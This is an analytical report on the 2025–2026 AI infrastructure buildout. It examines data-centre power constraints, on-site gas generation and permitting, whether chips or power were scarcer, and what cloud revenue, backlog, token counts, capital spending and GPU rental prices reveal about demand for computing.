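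Grid operators could also fit more users onto existing lines. The April report cites a study in which hyperscale sites drew on average 75% of the power their grid connections could supply, and smaller shared sites 57%. A customer that agrees to use less power at busy hours may need fewer grid upgrades and so connect sooner. Flexible connections and better grid technology could connect up to 1,600 GW of the more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Those projects include wind farms, solar parks and batteries as well as data centres.

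### Generating power on site

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got round the queue at its first large site, in Tennessee, with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. It scaled them back once a 150 MW grid connection was ready. Its Colossus 2 site in Mississippi also has its own power supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Oracle plans to generate power on site in New Mexico. Meta has chosen a different route and is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a power plant for it.

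An off-grid site needs more generating capacity than it uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW site has 20 turbines of 50 MW, each available 95% of the time, and that they fail independently. All 20 would be available only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. With six spares (1.3 GW in total), the site would be short of power for about two hours a year. The April report concludes that a 1 GW site needs 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines, or more if they are unreliable. Spares do not protect the site against a failure of the pipeline that feeds all the turbines.

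Spare turbines make on-site power expensive because they produce little for most of the year. Electricity from turbines that are available 85% of the time costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial users pay as little as $60 for grid power in states such as Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs more, on-site power costs roughly $190–300, compared with an average of $150 for industrial users.

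Companies that rent out accelerators can often afford this. At 70% of full load, a 1 GW site uses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 adds around $860 million for each year it runs on gas. That is about one month's rent, based on the Dwarkesh Podcast host's figure of $10–13 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing. Much of the rent has to pay for the chips, but opening a year early could still earn a site much more than the gas adds to its costs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* similarly argues that paying double for power generation might be worthwhile if it came sooner, because generation is only about 7% of the cost of building a data centre.

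On-site gas power isn't always faster to get than a grid connection. Gas turbines can take five years to arrive, and a site may need a new pipeline. In February 2026 work had not begun on three-quarters of the 50 GW of on-site plants that the IEA was tracking by satellite. By August American developers had plans for about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language article *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. In April the IEA expected only 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. It thought on-site projects would cover 6–13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity, which would leave most new sites dependent on the grid.

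### How many accelerators a gigawatt can run

Part of a site's power goes to cooling and electrical losses. At the best large sites, total power is 1.1–1.2 times what the servers use, so a 1 GW site has 833–909 MW for servers. Nvidia's B300 chip draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), or roughly 2 kW including its share of the power used by CPUs, memory and networking.

A check against memory supply gives a somewhat higher figure of 2.4 kW per B300. Analysts cited in the April report estimate that HBM output can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year, which is divided here by the 10.4 million B300s a year that memory supply allowed in late 2025.

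| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Total power ÷ server power | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Left for servers | 833 MW | 909 MW |
| Power per accelerator, with its share of the server | 2.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Accelerators | 347,000 | 455,000 |

One gigawatt can run about 350,000–450,000 current Nvidia accelerators. The actual number varies because other designs draw different amounts of power and a site needs some spare power.

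Oracle is developing a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, enough for roughly half a million accelerators. Larry Ellison of Oracle has said it could grow to 20 buildings, but people involved told The Information that the grid operator can supply only eight until new transmission lines are ready. An OpenAI manager told the same outlet that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

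### How much electricity data centres will need

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, gives 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

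Even 1,000 TWh would be a small share of world electricity demand, so the main problem is getting power to particular places. Kauf counts 21 large AI sites that developers are building in America, and all but two of them lie no more than 65 km from a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can now supply at their peak, and the IEA does not expect developers to build them all.

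The IEA's projection depends on the supply of chips as well as power, because the agency starts from the number of servers that manufacturers are likely to ship. In April it assumed that accelerator shipments would rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030 the industry would be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. Analysts think memory makers can already support more than that.

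That looks cautious compared with recent growth. Epoch AI found that the computing power of accelerators sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the performance per watt of leading chips has risen by 30–40% a year. If both trends continued, the power needed by each year's new accelerators would grow 1.8- to 1.9-fold annually, and data centres' annual electricity use would pass 1,000 TWh before 2030 if they could get the electricity. The IEA also modelled a faster case, in which manufacturers and grid operators clear the bottlenecks, but in April it thought these had made rapid growth in the next few years less likely.

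### Local opposition and the law

Many residents fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills and harm the local environment. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in the April report. The IEA has so far found no clear link between data-centre growth and electricity prices. But households can pay more if a utility upgrades its grid for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers.

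By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, which would freeze construction permits while officials study the effects. At least four counties in Indiana had enacted moratoriums. In April, Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have created the first statewide one. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that these measures have hardly affected supply, because the four counties had no data centres and developers had planned less than 5 MW in Maine. When a company expects to lose a local vote, it often withdraws and applies somewhere with less opposition.

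However, permits and opposition can delay even a project that has money and a customer. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two gas power plants. The applicant promised to keep each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a hearing.

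Oracle then dropped the turbines in favour of cleaner fuel cells, but these also need gas. The state's land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, while Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027.

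FERC is also trying to shorten the wait for grid connections. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told it to write a national rule for users of 20 MW or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Instead, on June 18th 2026, the commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large users or change them. They had 60 days to respond, and 30 days to report on whether their regions would have enough generation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that a national rule would probably have taken two to five years.

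One of the six is PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), FERC questioned whether PJM had adequate procedures for handling applications and studies, and whether its rules protected other customers from paying for upgrades that data centres need. The orders do not apply to the main Texas grid, which is outside FERC's control. Better procedures can speed up studies and discourage weak applications, but can do little for a site that needs a new transmission line.

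### Whether power or chips are scarcer

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was power, not the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying that Microsoft could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He lacked "warm shells", buildings that have power and cooling but no servers yet. More power stations elsewhere would not have fixed this shortage, because Microsoft needed finished buildings close to a power supply.

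Four months later, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that chips were now the main limit. Large cloud companies would have installed more accelerators if TSMC had had more 3nm capacity and memory makers had been able to keep up. If TSMC diverted a quarter of the 3nm wafers meant for smartphones to Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, it could make only about 0.7 million more of them, enough to fill roughly two gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

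Nadella was describing one company, and Chiam and colleagues were describing the whole industry, so both could have been right even in the same month. The wider evidence fits a shortage of both chips and power. Memory inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' in late 2025, and customers offered to pay for new memory production lines. If power had been the only limit, unused accelerators would have piled up and suppliers would have struggled to sell more parts. Developers also paid three times the grid price for gas power, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that land that already has a grid connection is selling very well. Developers would have had little reason to pay that much for power, and there would have been less demand for such land, if chips had been the only limit.

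Comparing the quantities does not settle the matter either. A year's supply of memory could support 10.4 million accelerators, which would need 23–30 GW of site power. The *World Energy Outlook* expects data-centre capacity to double by 2030, adding about 120 GW. Three-quarters of that would be for AI, or a little over 22 GW a year. But the two figures are likely to be close anyway, because the IEA bases its forecast on server shipments. Companies also order chips to fit the sites they expect to open, which keeps chip purchases and site capacity roughly matched.

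More American data-centre capacity appears to be under construction than reports in spring 2026 suggested. Those reports said that half of the capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation, which made power and equipment look like the tighter limit. They relied on an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction, but Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for space that companies rent. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in defending it, but the IEA's satellite tracking also shows rapid construction. The capacity of 93 large AI sites rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years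 to September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete.

Delays can still leave particular companies short of capacity. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, expected 100 MW at its New Jersey site by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running in mid-December, because equipment arrived late and installation took longer than planned. CoreWeave, another specialist cloud, had to wait for the developer Core Scientific to provide space in Texas. A company with dozens of sites can send its chips to another building more easily than one that depends on a few.

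The factor limiting a single company can also change within months. Microsoft was installing new GPUs faster by July 2026, but by October it was waiting for rented space. If accelerator output keeps growing at its recent pace, more companies are likely to run short of power, because a large user that applies for a grid connection today may not get one until the 2030s.

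## What revenue, backlog and usage figures say about demand in 2026

Limited supplies of chips and power hold back the use of AI only if customers want more computing than the industry can deliver. Cloud companies rarely publish the orders they couldn't fill, so outsiders judge demand from revenue, backlog, the number of tokens models process, and capital spending. All of these rose steeply in the year to September 2026, except Microsoft's backlog, which stopped growing in the last quarter.

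| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure revenue, growth on a year earlier | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Google Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | just under $25 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Microsoft's commercial backlog | $392 billion | $678 billion | $677 billion |
| Tokens per minute through Google's API | 7 billion | 22 billion | nearly 32 billion |
| Microsoft's capital spending | $34.9 billion | $41 billion | $45.2 billion |
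| Alphabet's capital spending | about $24 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |

The Azure growth rates use the definition Microsoft adopted in October, as listed in a ZeroHedge article reposted on Freedom Bunker. In July, Microsoft had reported 43% growth for the June quarter under the old definition.

### Revenue

Cloud revenue is what customers paid for computing, storage and software during the quarter. Azure took in $33.2 billion between July and September, according to *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). Its 48% growth implies revenue of about $22.4 billion a year earlier. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reported that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%, from $15.16 billion to $30.71 billion. Amazon Web Services (AWS) remained the largest cloud in the second quarter, according to Synergy Research Group figures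 cited in The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells hardware to all three, took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25th, more than three times as much as Azure.

During a shortage, these figures measure supply. If *D* is the number of machines customers want at price *p*, and *K* is the number available, then

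revenue = *p* × min(*D*, *K*).

When *D* is larger than *K*, revenue is *p* × *K*, and demand has no effect on it. Suppose a cloud company has 100 machines and customers want 120. A year later it has 148 machines and rents them all at the same price, so its revenue is up 48%. Revenue would be the same whether customers now wanted 150 machines, in which case the shortage would have almost gone, or 300, in which case the company would be turning away about half of the demand. We can therefore use a sold-out company's revenue to estimate the minimum demand, but not how far demand exceeded that minimum.

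Azure's growth fits this pattern. Microsoft said in July that it was on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years, or about 41% a year. Azure's revenue also grew 41% in the fiscal year to June. The close match is partly coincidence, because some of that capacity runs Microsoft's own products, and prices and efficiency changed during the year.

Price contributed to growth in the September quarter. Revenue from Foundry, Microsoft's service for building applications on AI models, more than tripled from a year earlier. Microsoft credited more efficient use of its GPUs, extra capacity allocated to customers and higher revenue per token, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Revenue per token may have risen because prices rose or because customers moved to more expensive models. Either change can raise Azure's sales even if customers run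 no more work.

Google's 103% is harder to interpret because it includes sales of hardware. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. A seller usually records revenue from hardware around delivery, but records rent as the customer uses the machine. A $40 million system would add $40 million to a single quarter's revenue if sold, but $2.5 million a quarter if rented for the same total over four years. A move from renting to selling would therefore temporarily speed up Google Cloud's growth even if customers used the same number of machines.

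Google Cloud's operating income also rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, or from 24% of revenue to 36%. We would expect higher margins in a shortage, because sellers can charge more, but a larger business can also raise its margins by spreading its fixed costs over more customers.

Nvidia's revenue comes from hardware that may not start running for months, so it reflects what buyers expect to need more than what they currently use. Adding it to cloud revenue would also count some demand twice. When an AI developer rents accelerators from Azure, the rent is revenue for Microsoft, and Microsoft's purchase of those accelerators is revenue for Nvidia.

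### What executives said about capacity

Microsoft says demand exceeds supply, and its results for the September quarter are a rough test of that claim. Azure grew 48%, compared with the company's July forecast of about 45%, a difference worth roughly $700 million. Some rented capacity arrived late, but efficiency gains made up for it. If Microsoft had had too few customers, those gains would mostly have left other machines idle.

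Microsoft's spending supports the account of late deliveries, though the company may instead have had spare machines and underestimated demand. Capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, compared with a July forecast of more than $50 billion, and Martin reports that the late capacity pushed some of that spending into later months. Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49–50% in the December quarter, again relying on efficiency gains to make up for some of the missing capacity.

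Hood told investors in July that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment" and pointed to spot-market prices as a sign of it. Azure's sales beat forecasts after early deliveries in the first half of the year, which supports her account.

Alphabet made similar statements throughout the year. According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained" and presented this as a sign of momentum. Google's next Pro model was months behind schedule at the time, so he had good reason to talk about demand. In October he said that Google was adding capacity to keep up with its cloud customers. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, he also said that developers' use of the new Gemini 4 Argon model had grown three and a half times as fast in its first week as their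 use of Gemini 3, despite limited capacity.

Alphabet's spending on capacity is better evidence of a shortage than Pichai's statements about it. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects renting cloud capacity from other companies to reduce margins in the near term, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). A company with plenty of suitable idle machines would have little reason to rent more at the expense of its profits. Alphabet is also selling TPU systems to others, which is odd for a company short of computing capacity. One possible explanation is that Google has more chips than it has powered buildings to put them in.

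Amazon said in the spring that it was earning money on new capacity as fast as it could install it, which fits the same account. But all three companies gain from saying that they are sold out. The claim reassures shareholders who worry about the cost of new data centres, and it encourages customers to sign earlier and for longer. Investors had reason to worry in October, when Alphabet reported that its spending had exceeded the cash from its operations for a second quarter in a row.

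Customer demand, rather than capacity, limits sales of some of these companies' products. For example, the number of paid commercial seats for Microsoft's office software, Microsoft 365, grew only 5% in the September quarter, and AlphaSense reports weaker sales execution for some versions.

### Backlog

A backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that the seller has not yet delivered. Most of that value does not come from customers waiting for machines, although backlog is often taken as a measure of unmet demand. A customer who has signed a contract for computing to be delivered in 2029 may have all the capacity it needs today. The backlog also excludes pay-as-you-go customers and anyone the seller turned away.

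Backlog depends as much on the length of contracts as on the amount of computing they cover. A customer that replaces a one-year contract for $10 million with a five-year contract for $50 million adds $40 million to the backlog without using any more machines. A shortage encourages longer contracts because customers want to be sure of getting capacity later.

Microsoft reported in October that its backlog of contracts had risen 73% in a year, to $677 billion. It expects to deliver only about 30% of that, roughly $200 billion, in the next 12 months. That part grew just 29%, down from 37% in July. The contracts also cover Microsoft's other commercial products, so even the part due within a year is only a rough guide to demand for accelerators.

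OpenAI accounts for much of the total. Microsoft said in July that its backlog had grown 84% in a year, from $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Other customers therefore accounted for at most $460 billion in June 2026 (1.25 × $368 billion, which assumes OpenAI owed nothing a year earlier), and OpenAI for at least $218 billion, or almost a third. But Microsoft also said that all the growth between March and June came from customers other than the developers of leading models.

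Microsoft also relies on OpenAI for current revenue. Martin reports that OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the September quarter, or roughly $10 billion. Nadella told investors that he did not want Microsoft's growth to depend on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity". When a backlog comes mostly from a few developers, it depends on whether they can raise enough money to pay, as well as on how much computing their users want.

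Google Cloud's backlog grew even faster. It stood at $240 billion at the end of 2025, according to Pichai in the *Q4 earnings call*, and reached $462 billion in March 2026 and $514 billion in June. The increase of more than $220 billion in the three months to March probably came largely from a few very large contracts. MarketBeat (2026) reported that Google expected just over half of the March total to become revenue within 24 months, an average of about $29 billion a quarter. The whole cloud business had taken in only a little over $20 billion in the March quarter. Google had therefore promised far more than its existing capacity could deliver, and would have to keep building to meet those contracts.

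The clearest contrary sign came from Microsoft in October. Its backlog slipped from $678 billion to $677 billion, and its commercial bookings, the value of contracts signed during the quarter, fell 12% from a year earlier. According to an article reposted by Freedom Bunker, Microsoft was turning old contracts into revenue faster than it was signing new ones, which would be a problem for later quarters if it continued. Hood said the backlog usually dips at this time of year, and that a large Azure contract had made the dip smaller than usual.

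The fall in bookings looks less serious over two years. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* shows that bookings rose 112% in the September quarter of 2025, which Microsoft attributed mainly to Azure commitments from OpenAI. After falling about 12% in the same quarter of 2026, bookings were still about 87% higher than two years earlier. Microsoft had also warned in July, before it reported the fall, that the previous year's OpenAI contracts would make growth in bookings and backlog uneven.

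Bookings can also stay flat during a shortage, because a company with little capacity to offer may sign fewer large contracts. Nadella's remark suggests that Microsoft might not want many more of the largest ones. But Microsoft's backlog excluding OpenAI grew only 25% in the year to June, while Azure's revenue grew 43% in the June quarter. The backlog is therefore much weaker evidence of unmet demand than Azure's sales are.

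### Tokens processed

Token counts come closer to measuring how much customers use AI models. In autumn 2025, Google (2025) said its models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) put the figure at 16 billion, up from 10 billion in the previous quarter. It reached 22 billion in the second quarter and nearly 32 billion in the third, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). At that rate, Google's models process about 46 trillion tokens a day for API customers, not counting use of the Gemini app or Google Search.

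The number of tokens sold through the API rose about 4.6-fold in a year, while Google Cloud's revenue doubled. API tokens are only part of the cloud business, so we can't divide one figure by the other to get a price per token. But the gap shows why we shouldn't take a fourfold increase in tokens to mean that customers are willing to spend four times as much.

Tokens also require very different amounts of computing. A large model performs far more arithmetic for each token than a small one. Reading a prompt usually takes less accelerator time than writing an answer of the same length, because an accelerator can process many tokens of the prompt at once. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, so the same contract may be 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another.

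Agents can increase token counts quickly. If a person asks a chatbot one question about a 50,000-token document, the model reads the document once. An agent that works through the same document in 20 steps, sending all of it to the model each time, processes a million tokens, not counting its output. The provider may reuse earlier calculations, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the repeated reading, but the total may still include those tokens. The agent may do more useful work than the chatbot, though probably not 20 times as much.

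Token use can fall when models improve. Microsoft says that its coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash, used in GitHub Copilot, reduced the median number of tokens by 10% while programmers accepted more of its code. If every model improved in this way, customers could get more work done with fewer tokens.

Like revenue, the token count includes only requests that the provider had the capacity to serve. Google's 4.6-fold increase matches Epoch AI's estimate of how much the world's capacity to run agents grew in the year to mid-2026. The match may be a coincidence, since Google's figure covers only its own API and Epoch AI's covers accelerators worldwide. But token use can grow very fast because supply is growing, even if the number of customers left waiting doesn't change.

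### Capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings, servers and other equipment it expects to use for years. Amazon plans to spend the most in 2026, about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), which also gives the upper end of Meta's range. The figure for Alphabet comes from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026), and Martin gives the figures for Microsoft and the lower end of Meta's range.

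| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Together the four plan to spend $720–740 billion. Alphabet had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year to meet its plan. It expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

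These plans show how much computing the companies expect to need, but changes in them can have little to do with demand. Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026 fell from roughly $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The July cut came from an accounting change. Microsoft began to assume its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which moved many future leases into a category it doesn't count as capital spending. The October cut came after rented capacity arrived late, which lowered Microsoft's spending in the same quarter that Azure's growth sped up.

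When memory prices rise, a company spends more without getting more machines. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and that part included higher memory and storage costs. So the 30% rise in its spending from a year earlier doesn't mean it bought 30% more computing.

Companies also build data centres to train their own models and to keep up with rivals. CNA reported that investors worried that the large technology companies were spending too much, but also that a company spending too little would fall behind. A company with the same fear may build data centres before it has enough customers to use them.

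## The price of renting accelerators and the price of using models

Renting Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, cost about 160% more in late October 2026 than at the start of the year. That year, AI developers cut the prices of many models, in one case by more than 80%. Both can happen during a shortage because better hardware and software produce more tokens per rented hour. Rising rents are some of the best evidence that accelerators are scarce, but only if the figures compare similar rentals.

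### How companies rent accelerators

A customer can rent an accelerator for anywhere from an hour to five years. Spot, or interruptible, capacity is what the provider has left over and can take back at short notice. On-demand capacity stays with the customer for as long as they pay, usually at a posted price. Longer contracts account for most rentals by value, according to SemiAnalysis' spring 2026 article *The Great GPU Shortage*. Buyers and sellers negotiate these privately, typically for one to three years, and the customer often pays about 25% in advance.

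Developers of leading models sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 MW of capacity at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Specialist AI clouds like these deals because lenders will finance a data centre that already has a customer.

Providers rarely change their on-demand prices. When demand rises, the machines sell out before the price goes up, so the share of machines in use is a better guide to demand than the price. Prices for one-year contracts respond faster, because smaller customers compete for them with large developers who need a little extra capacity.

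### Why price measures disagree

In mid-October one measure of the hourly rental price of an H100 was $2.74 and another was $3.53. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the lower figure comes from completed rentals at specialist AI clouds and gives more weight to the larger ones. The higher figure is the median of 36 on-demand prices that 34 providers advertised that week. Some of those offers may not have been accepted, and large customers negotiate discounts.

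The transaction index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, from about $2.62. Comparing that transaction price with October's advertised price of $3.53 would wrongly suggest a rise of 35%.

Even a single firm's price measures can move in different directions. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over the same months its composite index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers, and posted prices often lag contract prices. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February, so a customer could not have rented one at the posted price.

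Platts, a price-reporting agency owned by S&P Global Energy, began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia GPUs in December 2026, separately for on-demand and interruptible rentals. That should make prices easier to compare. But the index covers only short-term prices so far, and the great majority of deals are private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

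### Rents in 2026

The H100 is still much cheaper to rent than it was in the first shortage. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that it rented for about $4.70 an hour at launch in 2023 and soon for more than $8. SemiAnalysis' composite index averaged $6.62 in the second half of that year and had fallen to $2.79 by July 2025. One-year contracts were cheapest that autumn, and by April 2026 most cost between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour.

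Rents for newer chips have risen far more. Ornn, which sells data on the price of computing, runs an index of spot rents. Its index for the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, more than doubled from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported. Spot rents were flat in the summer, according to Tunguz (2026), but the index stood at $8.77 on October 20th.

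Ornn's price for the H200 rose from $2.03 in early March to $3.15 in late April, while the B200's lead over it widened from $0.28 to $1.80. By late November the H200's price was $6.53. The H100's price changed little until early May and then began to climb, according to a Russian-language article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. By October 23rd it was 35% above its January level, compared with 120% for the B200, Asianet Newsable reported.

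The price clearly rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain because these snapshots of Ornn's index are not fully consistent. A rise of 120% to about $8.77 would put the B200 at roughly $4 in January. The Russian article describes a fall of about 23% in the first quarter, which would take the price from $4 to about $3.10 instead of $2.31.

In the latest data, for the week to November 28th, the implied rental price of the B200 rose 4.7% while that of the newer B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, which pairs the same generation of GPU with Nvidia's own CPU, fell 10% in November. For many contracts, this was the first monthly fall the firm had seen.

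SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI and its data centres in February, also cut its prices in late November. Its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs fell from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to those of its largest customers, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*.

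Musk says that rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, where network speed matters little, and rising for large blocks with fast networks. He benefits from high rents, but he is also a buyer. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now': Elon Musk Rejects Future Hardware Promises* reports that he was asking other providers for GB300s in December, provided they were already running. If he is right, an index of small rentals could fall while the largest developers were still short of capacity.

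### Higher list prices and longer contracts

Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17–21% on October 1st, as Asianet Newsable reported. The last column shows EconoTimes' market prices for November 28th.

| GPU | Nebius, before | Nebius, from October 1st | Rise | Market price, late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% | $9.52 |
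| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% | $10.85 |

For the three newer GPUs, the market price in November was above even Nebius's new list price. Customers benefit from a list price below the market only if the provider has machines available. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon's cloud also raised the price of its Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for a fixed period, from $5.19 per H100-hour in August to $5.97 in October.

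In spring 2026 CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract to three years, according to daily.dev's *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*. A longer minimum can keep out a small company that could afford the hourly price. Renting 64 H100s at $2.35 an hour costs about $1.3 million for one year and $4 million for three. With 25% due in advance, the customer needs about $1 million at the start of a three-year contract, instead of $330,000 for one year. It also has to guess how much computing it will want in the third year.

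Sellers normally prefer short contracts when they expect prices to rise, because they can renew at a higher price. A three-year minimum makes more sense for a company that wants steady income to support its borrowing, or that doubts today's prices will last.

Estimates of longer-term rents also point to lower prices ahead. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) puts the hourly price of an H200 at 51% of the one-month price on a three-year contract and 44% on a five-year contract. If those two prices are consistent, the last two years of the five-year contract cost (5 × 44% − 3 × 51%) ÷ 2, or about a third of the one-month price. These are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to sell at these prices. Still, they fit a market in which buyers pay a high premium for machines now and expect to pay much less in 2030.

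### What old chips show about scarcity

The rent on an old accelerator depends on what a new one costs to rent. If a new chip does three times as much work and anyone can rent one for $6 an hour, nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for the old one. The old chip's rent can rise above $2 if the new one gets more expensive or sells out, or if customers have work that suits the old one better.

Ornn's cost estimates support both explanations. They use spot rents from September 1st and assume that the machines are always busy. With a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, a million output tokens cost $0.26 on an H100 and $0.16 on a B200. A customer who rented an H100 to run such a model paid about 60% more per token, which is hard to explain if B200s were easy to get.

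A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, was cheapest to run on the A100, a chip announced in 2020. Running it cost $0.12 on the A100, compared with $0.15 on the B200. There would therefore be some demand for old chips even without a shortage. The comparison is rough because the A100 and H100 figures come from different test setups.

A100 rents probably rose because demand increased, rather than because owners were retiring the machines. Between March and September, the A100 capacity listed by on-demand providers grew by 13%, and the share in use rose from 74% to 90%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100 capacity, while spot rents rose by 20%. Prices and quantities rise together when demand increases. An owner with idle machines would have had good reason to cut prices, since renting out an installed chip for another hour costs little more than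 the electricity.

Higher rents also affect depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and put the cost of capacity at about $15 billion per gigawatt. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) shows how much the assumed lifetime matters. Depreciation on $15 billion is about $2.7 billion a year over 5.5 years, but $3.75 billion a year over four. Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion.

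Straight-line depreciation, the simplest method, takes the same amount off an asset's value each year. A chip with a six-year life would lose half its value in three years, and if its rent fell at the same rate, a chip that started at $4 an hour would then rent for $2. In October 2026, every Nvidia GPU on Ornn's index rented for between 9% and 143% more than it would have if its rent had fallen this way, according to Sternstein (2026) in *Charts of the Week*.

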